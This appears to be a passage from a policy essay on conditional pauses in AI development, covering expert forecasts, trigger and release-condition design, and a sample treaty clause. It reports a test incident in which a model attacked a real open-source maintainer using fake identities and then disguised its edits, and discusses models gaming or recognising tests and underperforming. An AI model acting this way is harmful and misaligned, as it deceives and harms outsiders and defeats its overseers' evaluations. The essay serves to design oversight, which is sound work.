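The table gives median forecasts for some of the events. The researchers calculated each median separately, so the figures in a row may not average out to a group's overall estimate.

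| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if yes / no | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger | 0.25% | 1.3% / 0.1% | 5% | 17% / 23.4% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% |
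| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 20% | 6% / 32.4% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 5% | 2% / 23.8% |
| Countries enforce a pause of at least six months | 3% | 0.09% / 0.1% | 5% | 9% / 21.8% |
| AI solves one of several famous problems in mathematics | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% | 10% | 20% / 23.8% |

Skeptics would respond most to evidence of harm, lethal technology and AI systems seeking power. The concerned group already expects much of that and would respond most to progress on alignment. If people agreed that alignment had been solved, the concerned group's median risk estimate would fall to 2%, while the skeptics' estimate would not change.

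It is therefore hard to find one event that would alarm skeptics if it happened and reassure everyone else if it didn't. But a conditional pause could start on one kind of evidence, such as a demonstration of danger, and end on another, such as progress on alignment. Skeptics wouldn't have to find the alignment work persuasive, since most would be content to resume anyway.

The highest-scoring question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably assumed that if people whose judgment they trusted became more or less worried, there would be good evidence for it, rather than simply planning to follow the crowd. The concerned group would pay some attention to superforecasters who changed their minds, but the median skeptic would ignore alignment researchers who did. An alarm announced only by safety researchers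 might therefore do little to convince skeptics, the group that most needs convincing.

### Would either side cross its pause threshold?

The report also describes what a typical participant's own best question would look like. A skeptic who starts at 1% gives some event a 20% chance, and would raise their estimate to 3.4% if it happened and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. A concerned participant who starts at 25% gives some reassuring event a 20% chance, and would lower their estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't.

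If the speed-favoring side's pause threshold is 20% and the caution-favoring side's is 5%, neither person crosses their threshold. The skeptic would still build at 3.4%, even with the 7% threshold that better fits a short pause. The concerned participant would still want to wait at 6.2%. By Howard's measure, each person's best question therefore has no value to them.

The concerned participant is close enough to the threshold that a small change in assumptions would matter. If the chance of some other disaster were 0.7% a year instead of 0.5%, the threshold would be about 6.5%, and good news would be enough to change this person's mind. The skeptic is further from the threshold. With the death rate used for the 7% figure, the skeptic would want to pause at a 3.4% risk only if waiting a year cut that risk by more than about a fifth.

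These comparisons are rough because a pause threshold applies to the risk if development continues, while most participants seem to have estimated the overall risk, taking into account whatever governments and companies would do in response. One skeptic said that finding the dangerous abilities would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Someone who reasons this way may give a low risk estimate even after such a finding because they expect a strong response, and they may want that response.

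Skeptics who expect their estimates to change little aren't necessarily closed-minded. If someone puts the risk at 0.1%, they can't give more than a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, or more than a 0.5% chance to ever reaching 20%, without being inconsistent. Someone at 25% can consistently think it quite likely that good news will bring them down to 5%.

One skeptic thought the groups didn't need to agree on a number, because a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity and a 25% chance were both "too damn high" and should lead to the same policy. The median forecast for that outcome was 1% among skeptics and 32% in the concerned group. Another skeptic said their group considered a 1% risk high. If these two would support a pause at 1%, negotiators don't need to persuade them that the risk is higher. But neither said which policy they had in mind, and they may have meant mandatory testing rather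 than a pause.

People may also be bad at predicting how they will react. When the concerned group spent about ten minutes considering two growing disasters, its median estimate of the risk after such disasters was 37%. With about an hour, it was 17%, lower than the group's estimate if the disasters never happened. One participant said 90% and another 6%. Concerned participants also expected new AI policies to change their estimates very little, yet several lowered their estimates during the study because policymakers had begun to pay attention. So it would be risky to choose a trigger just because people say it would persuade them.

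### Looking for better questions

Perhaps the 22 participants didn't find the right cruxes. In a separate project at the Institute, reported in *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters about what would significantly change their estimate of the risk. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events that shows how the estimate changes along each branch. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions and put them to eight superforecasters.

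Questions from the interviews that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The next table shows some of the scores, as a percentage of the value of knowing for certain whether AI will cause extinction.

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective (by 2050) | 6.3% |
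| AI systems take basic freedoms from many people in a country (by 2030) | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.7% |
| Developers try to disable an AI that seeks power (by 2050) | 1.6% |
| Best question from the forecasting websites | 0.3% |

The method clearly helps, although eight forecasters is a very small sample. Even the best question leaves almost 94% of the uncertainty unresolved, and many people will be dead by the time it has an answer. One event that would count under the second-best question is an AI system freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for more than a year. These events would be persuasive because they are so bad, which also makes them poor triggers for anyone who wants to stop before serious harm occurs.

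Specialists thought extinction was more than twice as likely if AI took away people's freedoms in this way than if it didn't. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary wondered why, since such a shock could make everyone safer by frightening governments into acting. The Institute replied that only four to six specialists had answered each of these questions, and that those specialists might not expect such an event to provoke a strong response. It noted that concerned participants in the earlier study had expected deadly disasters to lower the risk, mostly for the reason the reader gave. A conditional pause would make a government response more dependable, because it would already be in place when the shock came.

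### What has happened since 2023

Progress in AI since 2023 need not have changed either group's view of the danger. One forecasting question was whether AI would solve the Collatz conjecture or an unsolved problem from Hilbert's list or the Millennium Prize list. Skeptics thought this twice as likely as the concerned group did, but by both groups' own forecasts, it should barely change either group's estimate of the danger.

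The median participant in each group also said it would make no difference whether US economic growth averaged at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. A collapse in AI investment would have reassured both groups, but investment has boomed.

The best shared crux may be hard to settle. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the organization was working in late 2025 toward the first industry-wide assessments of the near-term risk of losing control of AI, which is related to the crux but doesn't answer it. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary also pointed out that one of the criteria could be far harder to meet than the rest for models built to run on specialized hardware. Two people could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the answer was yes.

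Forecasts of AI progress have a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best result was 40.7%, but their forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 percentage points too low. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found much larger errors. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July.

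Some forecasters have changed their minds a lot. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down. Previously, the author who expected it soonest had given only even odds of its arriving before 2029. Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026) reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

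These forecasters have moved in the same direction on when powerful AI will arrive, but not on whether it will be dangerous. The direct test of the skeptics comes in 2030, when the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament are supposed to estimate the risk again for one of the study's questions. In 2023 the skeptics gave a 5% chance that the median estimate would be 5% or higher.

Skeptics have some reason to revise their estimates before then. Several had argued that 2100 was too soon for AI to become dangerous enough, and one said he would think differently about later centuries. If powerful AI arrives decades earlier than he expected, he should shift some of the risk he placed after 2100 to before it, which would raise his estimate. But his other arguments, such as the difficulty of killing everyone, don't depend on the date, so his estimate could reasonably stay well below the concerned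 group's.

### How the same evidence can leave people as far apart as before

Suppose a skeptic puts the chance of danger at 0.1% and a concerned person puts it at 25%. They see the same test result and agree that it is ten times as likely if the danger is real. The skeptic's estimate rises to 1% and the concerned person's to 77%. Both have reasoned correctly, but the gap has grown from 25 to 76 percentage points. If the result had been equally strong evidence of safety, their estimates would have fallen to 0.01% and 3.2%. In both cases, the concerned person's odds of danger remain about 333 times the skeptic's, because each multiplies their odds by the same likelihood ratio. Aumann's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that people start with the same beliefs, which *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes as problematic.

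People may also disagree about what the evidence means. If evaluators found that AI could replicate and evade shutdown, the median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold. Some concerned participants would become more worried because dangerous AI would seem closer, but others would be relieved that evaluators had caught it in time, and the concerned group's median estimate would stay at 25%. Skeptics and concerned participants might also picture different events, since a skeptic could imagine a model that barely passed the test while a concerned participant imagined one that resisted a government's attempts to turn it off.

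For a conditional pause, though, the gap between people's estimates matters less than whether each estimate is above that person's threshold for stopping. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would raise the skeptic's estimate to 50% and the concerned person's to 99.7%. Their odds would still differ by the same factor, but both would want to stop. After the evidence of safety, their estimates would be 0.01% and 3.2%, and both would want to continue.

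The best shared crux is much weaker than that. It would multiply the median skeptic's odds by about 10, but reaching a threshold of 20% requires multiplying them by about 250. Three independent signs of that strength would be enough, but the study didn't measure how people would react to several at once. The signs probably wouldn't be independent either, since a model that can copy itself is also more likely to show other dangerous abilities.

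## How should the trigger and the release condition be written?

Negotiators who agree on a danger sign still have to define it precisely enough that two people independently reading the same test results would agree on whether it has appeared. AI companies have mostly not done this. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the companies' thresholds are largely qualitative, and gives the example of "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. The danger is real, but regulators can't enforce this threshold consistently without knowing how much help counts as meaningful.

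### What a trigger can measure

| Trigger | What it measures | Typical false alarm | Typical miss | Side it tends to favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability shown in tests | What a model can do when testers push it | The model passes an exam but couldn't do the real task | Testers never look for the dangerous ability | Caution if the tests are easy to pass, speed if they are hard |
| Estimated risk | The chance and size of future harm | Experts guess too high at several steps | Experts guess too low at several steps | Whichever side picks the experts |
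| Incident | Harm or misconduct that has already happened | A harmless episode in an odd setting | Nobody notices, or the first incident is the catastrophe | Speed |
| Computing power | Calculations used to train a model | A very large but harmless model | A dangerous model that took little computing power | Caution |
| Rate of progress | How fast AI is improving | A burst of progress in harmless skills | A danger that arrives at the usual pace | Caution |

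Computing power is the easiest of these to measure. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer it because a limit on training can stop a model from being built, while tests for dangerous abilities find only the dangers their designers thought of. But the computing power used to train a model is weak evidence of danger. Someone who puts the risk at 1% has little reason to raise that estimate after learning that a model took 10^25 calculations to train, and so has little reason to pause.

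Choosing the limit is also hard. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for such agreements and found limits ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Any fixed limit also goes out of date. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, after three years developers could stay under the limit and still build a model that once needed eight times as much computing power. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore adjust the limit when a model matches earlier performance with less computing power.

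An estimated level of risk is the only one of the five that people can compare directly with their pause thresholds. US nuclear regulators set a goal of this kind when they aim to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. But nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, and nobody can do that for AI. Researchers who model AI risk often break a disaster into steps, estimate the chance of each and multiply. If one panel of experts puts each of five steps at 50% and another puts each at 70%, the first arrives at 3% and the second at 17%. A 5% trigger would then stop development under the second panel's estimate but not under the first's.

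Some laws set a numerical threshold for how severe a harm must be, but not for how likely it must be. For example, California's SB 53, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, requires developers to assess risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Incidents are more persuasive than estimates because they have happened, but they can trigger a pause only if someone notices them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models got into outside computer systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, so the company learned of a January incident only in August 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A company that isn't looking may never discover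 its incidents, and an incident trigger gives companies a reason not to look.

A trigger based on the rate of progress would stop development when AI began improving unusually fast. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes a version that applies to AI that can, by any means, make AI abilities improve dramatically faster than they did from 2022 to 2024. This could happen, for example, if AI systems took over AI research. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, argues that it would then be hard to set an upper limit on what AI could do next, so developers could no longer rule out the other dangers on their lists. However, those who favor speed are unlikely to accept fast progress alone as a reason to stop, because it is what they want.

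### Karnofsky's if-then commitments

Most triggers that companies have adopted concern abilities. Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, explains how such a trigger works through a single example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). (He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.)

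He starts with the threat that an AI model might act as an expert adviser to someone who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon. He assumes this person has a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. He then defines the tripwire, his word for the ability that sets off the commitment. A model reaches it if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

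Nobody can run that experiment, so testers need substitutes. They could ask volunteers to attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with the model's help, but this is slow and expensive. More often they ask the model questions about biology. A model that can't answer them probably can't guide a novice through the real work, but a model that can answer them may still be unable to guide one. Because answering questions is so much easier than the real task, Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when tests suggest the tripwire is near.

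The developer must then ensure that determined users reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and that terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even store it. In practice this probably means pausing development as its models approach the tripwire. Outside auditors, and eventually regulators, would check that the developer keeps its promise.

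In this format, the safeguards are the release condition, so a company that prepares them in time never has to pause. Karnofsky hoped this would appeal to both sides, since people who doubt the danger would have to accept little more than testing. But he accepts that tests can never completely rule out a dangerous ability, so the format probably can't be cautious enough for some people who think the risk is huge and imminent. He also thinks it suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

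Karnofsky's later article proposes six candidate tripwires. Each had to involve a plausible threat, a need for demanding safeguards, very large potential damage, a workable test and a chance of appearing fairly soon. He defined very large damage as a real possibility of losses above $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of losses above $10 billion. He paired each tripwire with a test he calls a limit eval, the hardest that anyone could practically run.

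| Tripwire | Hardest practical test |
|---|---|
| Guiding a nonexpert to a basic chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt safe tasks of similar difficulty with the model's help |
| Raising a modest state weapons program to the level of top experts | People with some training attempt safe tasks that normally need top experts |
| Making professional persuasion far cheaper | Experts use AI to try to beat the best known cost per vote changed |
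| Raising a modest state's hacking to the level of leading intelligence services | Security staff use the model to attack partners who have agreed to it |
| Greatly speeding up the discovery of serious software flaws | Researchers see whether the model raises their rate of discovery |
| Automating or greatly speeding up AI research | The model attempts real research tasks, and developers watch for faster progress overall |

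Karnofsky argues that when a model passes a limit eval, testers should assume a strong possibility of danger, because they have no harder test left that could show otherwise. The model might still be harmless in the real world. He offers the list of tripwires as a starting point, and thinks the case for very high damage is probably weaker for the two hacking tripwires than for some of the others.

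### Eighty percent of what?

The ability to replicate was the trigger in the anonymous researcher's 2023 proposal and appeared in some early company policies, but it is not on Karnofsky's list. Painter, who directs policy at METR, says he now sees automated AI research as the more important turning point. The 2023 proposal is still worth examining because it sets a numerical threshold of 80% of the subtasks with 80% reliability.

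Suppose replication takes ten subtasks in a row. A model that has just reached the trigger succeeds at eight of them 80% of the time and at the other two, say, 10% of the time. Its chance of completing all ten without a mistake is 0.8^8 × 0.1^2, or about 0.2%. So the trigger fires well before the model can replicate dependably, as the researcher wanted.

The margin is much smaller if the model can try again after a failure. With three attempts at each subtask, its chance of success rises to 99% on each of the eight easier ones and 27% on each of the two harder ones, so its chance of completing all ten rises to about 7%. Whether a real model can retry depends on the subtask. It can try another password if one is rejected, but it might not get another chance after a bank freezes its account.

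Chance also affects the test. A model that really succeeds at a subtask 70% of the time has a 38% chance of succeeding at least eight times in ten tries, but only about a 2% chance of succeeding at least 80 times in 100. A clause that gives the 80% figures but not the number of tries therefore gives whoever runs the test considerable influence over the result.

### Three drafts and one incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the most the models could do, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In 10 of the 122 runs, a model took action against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6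 Sol.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The model had no instructions about whether to deceive people.

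Here is how three plausible triggers would have handled the incident. The first borrows California's figures.

| Development stops if... | Does it fire? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | No | AISI found no real-world harm |
| A model breaks out of a secure test environment | No | The testers had allowed internet access, and no model tried to break out |
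| A model tries, on its own initiative, to deceive or harm people outside its task, whether or not it succeeds | Yes | Mythos 5 used fake identities and malicious code against a real maintainer |

Under the first draft, the trigger would not have fired until an attack succeeded. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Under the second draft, which sounds strict, the result here depended on a network setting that the testers had chosen. The 2023 replication trigger would not have fired either, because nobody was measuring replication.

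Only the third draft is triggered, and a small change in its wording could prevent that. If it required the model to act "knowingly", the result would be unclear, because AISI could not establish to what extent the model believed its targets were real. If it required the misconduct to happen in ordinary use, misconduct in a test wouldn't count. If it required repeated misconduct, it would treat the two companies differently. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. But the nine runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

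The two sides could also disagree about whether this was a false alarm. Those who favor speed could point to the missing filters and to a faulty prompt that, in some runs, made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits. Those who favor caution could reply that the model behaved this way in some runs even with the instructions it needed.

The third draft also depends on close monitoring. The behavior began on July 25, and the institute noticed it on July 28, when traffic through the anonymity network Tor set off a general security alert. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that AISI has since searched around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behavior.

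### How tests mislead

A test can make a model look weaker than it is if testers prompt it badly or if someone later gives it better tools, so Karnofsky wants skilled people to have the time and resources to get its best performance. A test can also make a model look stronger than it is if its training data included similar problems and it memorized the answers.

Testers can also run out of hard enough tasks, because showing the limit of a model's ability means giving it harder tasks until it fails. Painter says that for one study METR built AI research tasks that took human experts eight hours, and by early 2025 the best models were already doing about as well as the experts did in their first two hours. He expected companies to find it increasingly hard to argue that their models can't do dangerous things. They would have to base their safety arguments on safeguards instead, and they might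 need triggers based on incident reports or on how people use the models.

Testing what a model will do is even harder than testing what it can do. AISI calls this "a significantly harder scientific problem", since testers have to find out whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop raised this concern, along with the risk that developers will game the tests. After the July incident, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

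A model that believes a situation is only a test can also behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in simulations. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

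They recommend treating such behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right for a trigger, because if testers threw out such results, a model could avoid setting it off just by writing that nothing around it was real. July's evidence also suggests that models don't reliably distinguish real people from imaginary ones, which weakens the argument a critic who favors speed could make, that a model which attacks only imaginary people is less dangerous than one which attacks real people.

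### Who judges the test, and who has to prove what?

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty that combines several kinds of trigger. Computing power serves only as a filter. If a training run exceeds a set limit, public safety institutes test the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms check the developer's security and its safety practices. If the institutes judge the risk unacceptable, governments must make sure development pauses. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and to be effective it would have to include the United States and China.

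Developers usually know best how to get good performance from their own models, but they have an obvious interest in the result. Public institutes have less of a conflict of interest, but security rules may limit them to testing models built in their own countries. American and Chinese institutes would then each judge their own country's companies, and each country would have to trust the other's results. The treaty proposal suggests international inspections to reduce suspicion, but these would mainly cover chips and data centers.

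The proposal is unclear about what happens when testers can't decide. It says the institutes should be "convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which places the burden of proof on the developer. But it also says governments step in if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which places the burden on the institutes. If an institute is unsure, neither condition is met.

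If a result is unclear, the developer could hold development briefly while a second institute repeats the test. Someone who puts the risk at 1% would accept at most about two days of stopped development in exchange for even a very good test, so the hold should cover as little work as possible. The developer might stop making the model in question stronger but continue its other work.

The safety margin has to allow for chance as well as poor testing. Karnofsky's line is a 10% success rate among novices. If 100 volunteers attempt the harmless version of the task and the trigger is ten successes, a model exactly at that line has a 45% chance of not setting it off. With a trigger of five successes, that chance falls to about 2%. The lower trigger would also stop about 5% of models whose true rate is 2%, and the speed-favoring side would have to accept these false alarms.

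Scholefield and colleagues contrast two positions on who should carry the burden of proof. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and recommends designing tests that would leave them in no doubt, such as a randomized trial of whether nonexperts could make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil think developers should have to provide positive evidence of safety, as companies in other high-risk industries do. They concede that developers can't yet explain how their systems reach conclusions, so regulators might have to settle for broader risk assessments.

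The same estimate of risk can allow development or stop it, depending on who has the burden of proof. Suppose everyone agrees that the risk is 10%. Developers can continue if the rule lets them build until someone shows that the risk is above 20%, but they must wait if the rule bars them from building until they show that it is below 5%. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban until there is scientific consensus and public support, puts the whole burden on those who want to build.

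The default also determines who gains from vague wording. "Broad scientific consensus" is as vague as "meaningful uplift", since nobody has said how many scientists it takes or who counts them. But the ban stays in force while people argue about whether scientists have reached a consensus, whereas developers go on building while people argue about whether a model has provided meaningful uplift. So those who favor caution have more reason to insist on a precise trigger, and those who favor speed on a precise release condition.

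A conditional pause can shift the burden of proof from testers, who have to show danger before the trigger fires, to developers, who have to show safety afterward. The Statement on Superintelligence would put a similar burden on developers, though a conditional pause might cover only one line of models. Those who favor speed give up their preferred default only when there is evidence of danger.

### When may work resume?

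Passing the original test on a second try shouldn't be enough to end a pause. A developer could train the model to pass that particular test, and AISI has warned that evaluations can't yet certify any system as safe.

There are few precedents for a good release condition. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. The treaties mostly set out how a country may leave before the goal has been met. Finke is writing about an international limit on computing power that governments raise in steps, but a single company that wants to end a pause faces the same problem.

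Finke grades possible conditions on how accurately they reflect the danger, how easily everyone can verify them, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether they have worked before. A fixed end date is easy to verify but has almost no connection to safety, and companies could spend the pause preparing to develop AI rapidly once it ends. Finke gives progress in safety research and in society's readiness the highest grade for accuracy, but only a medium one for ease of verification.

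A period without AI incidents is easier to check, but it is weak evidence that stronger systems would be safe. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also stage incidents. Requiring a single global AI project could give one country a veto if the agreement couldn't end until that country joined.

Whether a developer satisfies a release condition can depend on which test the condition specifies. In a trial that Finke describes, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the organizers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

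Since nobody yet knows how to write a good release condition, Finke recommends writing it later. An agreement would run for five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments couldn't agree on conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could withdraw with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a large AI data center has taken so far. The option to withdraw would let members respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

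Under this plan, a deadlock could end the limits. A government that wanted to resume building could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait. Finke would require governments to approve the conditions so that the rules are neither too strict nor too lax, but if one government can block both the conditions and an extension, the burden of proof returns to those who want to keep the limits. If the limits continued through a deadlock, a government that never wanted AI development to resume could block every condition. Negotiators could instead give the decision to a panel that decides by a large majority rather than unanimously.

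### A sample clause

A clause that puts these pieces together might read as follows. The numbers are placeholders for the parties to negotiate.

> At least every three months while it trains or uses a model above the agreed computing limit, the developer gives a public institute full access to the model and helps the testers get its best performance. The developer stops training this model and any stronger one if either of two things happens: (a) at least five of 100 novices complete a harmless stand-in for making a biological weapon with the model's help, and significantly fewer do so without it; or (b) in two runs that had no contact with each other, the model tries on its own initiative to do serious harm to people outside its task, real or simulated, whether or not it succeeds and whatever reason it gives. A panel of five declares the result within 30 days. Developers choose two members,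 public institutes choose two, and these four choose the fifth. If the result is unclear, the developer may not train the model further while a second institute repeats the test, for up to 60 days. If the result is still unclear, training may resume. The pause ends when four of the five members agree that the developer has found the cause of the danger sign and that its safeguards have withstood a 30-day challenge open to the public. The panel reviews the pause every six months, but the pause does not expire automatically.

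Part (b) might not have fired in July, because the institute would first have had to establish that two of the nine Mythos 5 runs had no contact with each other. It probably would have fired by October, when Järviniemi and colleagues had seen the behavior recur in their simulations. GPT-5.6 Sol's single run would not have been enough to trigger it.

People who favor speed would object most to the fourth paragraph, because two panel members who opposed AI on principle could keep a company closed indefinitely, however good its safeguards were. They would also complain that part (b) could stop a company because of what its model, with its filters off, did to imaginary people, while a rival that hadn't signed carried on. They would probably ask for an escape clause like the one Karnofsky describes, which lets a company drop its commitments if someone who isn't following them is close to building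 a more capable model.

The caution-favoring side would see that escape clause as a way out for any company with a fast competitor, but it would object most to the second and third paragraphs. They name only two dangers, so a developer could keep training a model that was dangerous in a third way. A model that recognized its tests and behaved well in them would never trigger part (b), and after two unclear results the developer could resume making it stronger.

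## Does waiting for a sign leave enough time to act?

A precise trigger is useless if it fires when there is no time left to stop. Many people who favor caution reject the conditional pause because they expect the danger sign to come too late, or not to come at all because the model detects the test and performs below its ability. Westover criticizes the plan to halt only when auditors reject a company's safety argument, comparing it to driving toward a cliff and braking near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should slow down earlier, in case the brakes are weaker than expected.

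### How early the trigger must be

After a model reaches the trigger level, testers have to detect that it has, someone with authority has to decide that the result counts, and developers have to stop, or officials have to make them. AI keeps improving during the time this takes, which is called the lead time.

The sample clause calls for tests every three months and a ruling within 30 days. A model that reaches the trigger level the day after a test could therefore keep improving for about four months, even if the developer stops as soon as the panel rules. Detection can take longer, as when Anthropic learned only in August 2026 of an incident that had happened in January.

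Without such a clause in force, a legislature has to pass a law or governments have to agree on a treaty. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in May 1985, and the Montreal Protocol, which restricts the chemicals responsible, took effect in January 1989. That was quick for a treaty, and governments had adopted a framework for it before the report came out.

If ability doubles at a steady rate, the lead time determines how far below the dangerous level the trigger has to be:

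trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose testers measure the longest task a model can finish, in the hours a skilled person would need, and a model becomes dangerous at 160 hours, or about a month's work. If this task length doubles every four months and a pause takes a year to put in place, it will double three times before development stops, so the trigger has to be set at one-eighth of the dangerous level, or 20 hours. If it doubles every two months, it will double six times, and the trigger has to be set at one sixty-fourth, or 2.5 hours. The table gives the trigger level as a share of the dangerous level.

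| Lead time | Doubles every 8 months | Doubles every 4 months | Doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 77% | 59% | 35% |
| 6 months | 59% | 35% | 12.5% |
| 12 months | 35% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 24 months | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.02% |

If the lead time were as long as the Montreal Protocol's, about 44 months, and the measured quantity doubled every four months, the trigger would have to be set at about one two-thousandth of the dangerous level.

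If AI improves faster than negotiators expect, the pause can come too late. If they assume that the length of task models can complete doubles every four months, a trigger at 20 hours leaves a year before models reach the assumed dangerous level of 160 hours. If it actually doubles every two months, models will reach 160 hours in six months and manage tasks eight times as long by the time the pause begins. The doubling time may also shrink as AI takes over more AI research. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before, task length will double almost five times in a year instead of three, and the trigger has to be about one twenty-eighth of the dangerous level instead of one-eighth. Nobody knows the dangerous level either, and if it might be half the estimate, the trigger has to be halved too.

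A trigger this early comes close to an unconditional pause. The best models of early 2025 matched about two hours of expert work on METR's research tasks, so a trigger at 2.5 hours might well have fired that year. People who favor speed have little reason to accept it, because many harmless models would also set it off. Suppose it fires in 95% of cases where going ahead would end in catastrophe and in 50% of cases where it wouldn't. An alarm is then only 1.9 times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises a 1% estimate of the risk to just under 2%, far below a pause threshold of 20%.

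### An argument about safety margins

Readers of the 2023 proposal argued about this in the comments. One thought it made sense to pause at the last point that was still probably safe, but didn't see why AI hadn't already reached it. This reader expected sudden progress because human brains are not much larger than chimpanzee brains, yet humans can do vastly more. A modest increase in computing power might similarly take AI from automating a fifth of mental work to all of it. The reader thought there was a 70% chance that this would take between about 3 and 300 times as much computing power. Developers often used ten times as much for each new model as for the last, so two or three new models might be enough.

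A defender of the proposal replied that, unless companies ignored the rule, the pause could fail only if the AI escaped during training or testing, or deliberately did badly on the tests. Both seemed extremely difficult to the defender, probably beyond what a human could do in the AI's position. The defender thought there was a negligible chance that a model could do either before it could pass 10 of the 12 tasks in a test from the group now called METR.

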